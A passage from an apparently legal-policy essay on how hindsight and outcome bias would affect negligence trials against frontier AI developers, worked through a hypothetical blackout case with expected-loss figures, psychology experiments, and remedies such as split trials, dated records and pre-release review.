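1/2,000 × 3/52 × 0.6 × $1.38 billion ≈ $24,000.

On those figures a prudent company could have declined to spend $200,000. If jurors who know about the blackout put the chance beforehand at 1 in 20, the expected loss becomes 100 times larger, the saving rises to $2.4 million, and the company looks careless. Omitting almost any precaution would look just as bad.

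The experiments described here don't show whether jurors would be wrong by a factor of 100, because none tested a probability as low as 1 in 2,000. If hindsight doubles the odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, jurors would put the chance at about 1 in 1,000. If it adds 10.8 percentage points, they would put it at about 1 in 9.

| Jurors' estimate of the yearly chance | Expected saving from keeping the system on | Was it worth $200,000? |
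|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (the evidence in 2027) | $24,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 (odds doubled) | $48,000 | No |
| 1 in 20 | $2.4 million | Yes |
| 1 in 9 (10.8 points added) | $5.2 million | Yes |

The company would look careless only if the odds were above about 1 in 240. Doubling the odds would not take them past that point, but few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, so a much larger error is plausible.

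Hindsight does not matter in every case. If the company could have protected itself for $10,000, for example by having the model refuse security work for three weeks, it was careless on any of these estimates. It was also careless on any of them if it skipped a moderately priced precaution against the very largest losses. For those losses, hindsight would mainly affect whether releasing the model at all seems reasonable. A 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a $50 billion loss is an expected loss of $25 million a year, which a model worth $1 billion a year easily justifies. If hindsight raises the estimate to 1 in 20, the expected loss is $2.5 billion a year and the release itself looks negligent.

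Even jurors who accept its estimate may judge the company harshly because the outcome was bad, which psychologists call outcome bias. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes an experiment by Baron and Hershey in which everyone knew that 8 percent of patients died from a certain heart operation. People still rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse if the patient had died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues confirmed the effect with 692 participants. Frontier AI laws concern the most severe injuries, and severity also seems to make judgments harsher, though the findings are less consistent. Peters reports that anesthesiologists who reviewed 21 cases were 31 percent less likely to call the care appropriate if they thought the injury was permanent rather than temporary.

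### Whether reasonable assurance resists hindsight better

Reasonable care requires jurors to estimate again how probable the harm was beforehand, and hindsight distorts that estimate. Under reasonable assurance, they would ask whether the company's evidence justified high confidence. The blackout does not change the fact that the company's testers failed to get past its filter in 10,000 attempts. The study of probable cause gives this argument some support. Its judges also had to decide whether the information in hand justified a belief, and they answered consistently even while their probability estimates shifted.

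But knowing the outcome also changes which evidence seems important. Fischhoff had students rate the relevance of each statement in the account they read. One statement was that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated it highly relevant, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it much less relevant. Asking students to ignore the ending did not remove the difference. Suppose none of the company's 10,000 attempts was spread over several accounts. Jurors who know that the criminal used six accounts would see this gap at once and might find it inexcusable. In 2027 the gap may have been one of dozens in a sensible test plan.

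Auditors are the closest comparison because they already work to a standard of reasonable assurance. Peters reports that Lowe and Reckers asked members of an Arizona jury pool to rate auditors' work in a hypothetical case, and that those who knew of a bad outcome gave significantly lower ratings. Guthrie cites another study that found hindsight bias in judges evaluating auditors. A juror who thinks an auditor's work was poor will probably also think the evidence was insufficient, though the two judgments are not quite the same.

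A plaintiff's expert could make hindsight bias worse by running a test the company omitted and showing that it reveals the flaw. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues also replicated an experiment on how people judge scientific results, with 608 participants, and again found hindsight bias. Jurors who have seen the expert's result may well think the company should have guessed it.

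Before a jury, then, reasonable assurance would probably shift hindsight bias from jurors' estimates of the probability of harm to their judgments of the tests. It could also make it easier to find against the developer, because a juror's distrust of the tests may be enough, whereas under reasonable care the juror must also find something that a careful company would have done differently. The standard would be more likely to resist hindsight bias if specialists applied it, or if detailed rules set in advance how much testing was sufficient, as the nuclear rules do for steel.

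### When the outcome is real evidence

Jurors are sometimes right to take the outcome into account. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, thinks the legal literature has confused this rational inference with hindsight bias, although he believes the bias also exists.

Suppose that one developer in ten does sloppy assessments, and that a sloppy developer's model has a 1 in 100 chance of enabling an attack, against 1 in 2,000 for a careful developer's. Before the attack, a juror who knew nothing else about a company should think there was a 10 percent chance that it was sloppy. After the attack the chance is

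(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0005) ≈ 69 percent.

This inference is strongest when jurors know little about what the company did. Once they have read its test plans and heard from its engineers, they can judge its care directly, and the attack adds less evidence. The attack may also prove that the model was dangerous without proving that anyone could have known. Courts partly recognize this. Rachlinski notes that they do not let suits proceed when a bad outcome is the only evidence of negligence, except under the *res ipsa loquitur* rule.

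### Experiments and real trials

Peters argues that hindsight bias may be weaker in real trials than in experiments. Real jurors have more at stake than students filling in a form, hear fuller evidence and a defense lawyer's answer, and have to explain their views to each other. He thinks no single difference is likely to remove the bias, but together they could weaken it considerably. Other factors favor defendants, including jurors' suspicion of plaintiffs' motives and the difficulty many victims have in getting to court. Correcting only the errors that help plaintiffs could therefore make verdicts less accurate overall.

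The verdicts for USA Swimming and Toyota, both in cases with badly injured plaintiffs, show that real juries can clear a defendant after serious harm, but two cases are too few to show how often they do. Verdict statistics don't settle the matter either, because even the best court data usually record only a few facts about each case, as *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* explains. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that lawyers and clients settle most suits, without a jury's discussion to correct their view of the case. Peters's argument gives good reason to doubt that the rise from 24 to 57 percent would occur in a courtroom, but nobody has measured what the figures would be there.

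### Warnings and split trials

The simplest remedy, a warning from the judge to jurors, has the worst record. In one version of the drawbridge case, the judge reminded participants that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The result was practically the same as without the warning. The Jury Expert also reports that single warnings do not work. Rachlinski adds that paying people for accurate answers does not remove the bias.

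Some researchers have reduced the bias by making people write down how other outcomes could have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest putting this on the verdict form. Ortiz's jurors, for example, would have to list reasons a criminal might have failed to find the flaw. Rachlinski thinks such methods are too foreign to courtroom procedure to be practical, but a written question would be a modest addition to a form that California jurors already fill in.

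Courts can also split a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear about the injuries. Peters cites a study of mock trials in which defendants won more often when the trial was split, although plaintiffs who did win received more. Splitting the trial should help most with the effect of the injuries' severity. It does little about hindsight itself, because jurors still know that something went wrong. In Ortiz's case they would probably remember the blackout from the news. The split would also put the AI company at some disadvantage, since the size of the possible loss is part of what a careful company had to weigh. The judge could let jurors hear what losses the company had predicted, instead of what happened to Ortiz.

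### Dated records and later repairs

A record written before the harm protects against false memories. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterward, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened. A company's engineers could make the same mistake in good faith and testify that everyone had known the monitoring gap was dangerous. A dated estimate of 1 in 2,000 would show that they were misremembering.

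A record written beforehand would not necessarily correct a jury's hindsight bias. Participants in both versions of the drawbridge case received the same memorandum, supposedly written before the events by the city's disaster commission, and still reached different conclusions. The memorandum warned of a flood without estimating its probability, so a record that gives a number and the reasons for it might do better. That number could also provoke jurors who dislike companies weighing lives against costs. On balance, a record seems worth keeping, but the experiments only indirectly support using one to correct hindsight bias.

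After an accident, a careful company fixes the problem, and the repair can make its earlier failure to do so look foolish. Federal and California rules therefore generally bar evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence, though a plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Guthrie describes an experiment in which Landsman and Rakos gave Ohio judges a case about a man burned while pouring gasoline on a pile of leaves. None of the judges who read only the basic facts held the maker of the gasoline can liable, but 25 percent of those who also read about a later recall letter that a court had excluded did. Among jurors, 8.8 percent found the maker liable without the letter and 27.3 percent with it.

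The rule therefore works only if whoever decides the case never learns of the repair. In a jury trial, the judge can keep it from the jurors, but a judge sitting alone has to read the evidence to exclude it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* that judges struggle to disregard inadmissible information. AI developers also tend to announce their fixes publicly, as Anthropic did after its models misbehaved in 2026, so some jurors may already know about them.

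### Custom and review before release

A court can rely on a standard that existed before the accident instead of trying to correct jurors' estimates. Rachlinski argues that this is partly why courts give weight to custom and safety regulations. The blackout cannot change what an industry's practice was in 2027. The safe harbors in some AI bills would have a similar effect. But this helps only if the standard was good, and AI developers' customs are new, uneven and in places very weak. Peters opposes greater deference to custom until researchers know more, because it would clearly favor defendants. He would rather test more even-handed changes, such as letting jurors take notes and ask questions, or requiring unanimous verdicts.

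Some scholars would offset hindsight bias by raising the plaintiff's burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence. Rachlinski objects that this could correct too little or too much, since nobody knows how large the bias is in a given case. Strict liability would avoid the problem because jurors would not have to decide what the company should have foreseen, but careful companies would be liable too.

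Of these remedies, only review before release lets someone judge the developer's care without knowing the outcome. The planning hearing in the drawbridge experiment was a review of this kind. Its result is also a reason for caution, because a reviewer who has never seen a disaster may take the risk of one too lightly, especially when deciding quickly and using tests that the company chose.

A review also gives a later court an opinion to compare with its own impression. If an independent expert read the company's file in 2027 and thought the monitoring gap was acceptable, jurors would have an opinion from someone without hindsight or a stake in the product. If the expert objected, Ortiz's lawyer would have much better evidence than the blackout itself. After the fact, a court could get a weaker form of this evidence by asking an expert to assess the file without being told what happened,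 though it would be hard to find one who had not heard of the attack. Illinois's yearly audits will also produce dated opinions, but only on whether developers followed their own frameworks.
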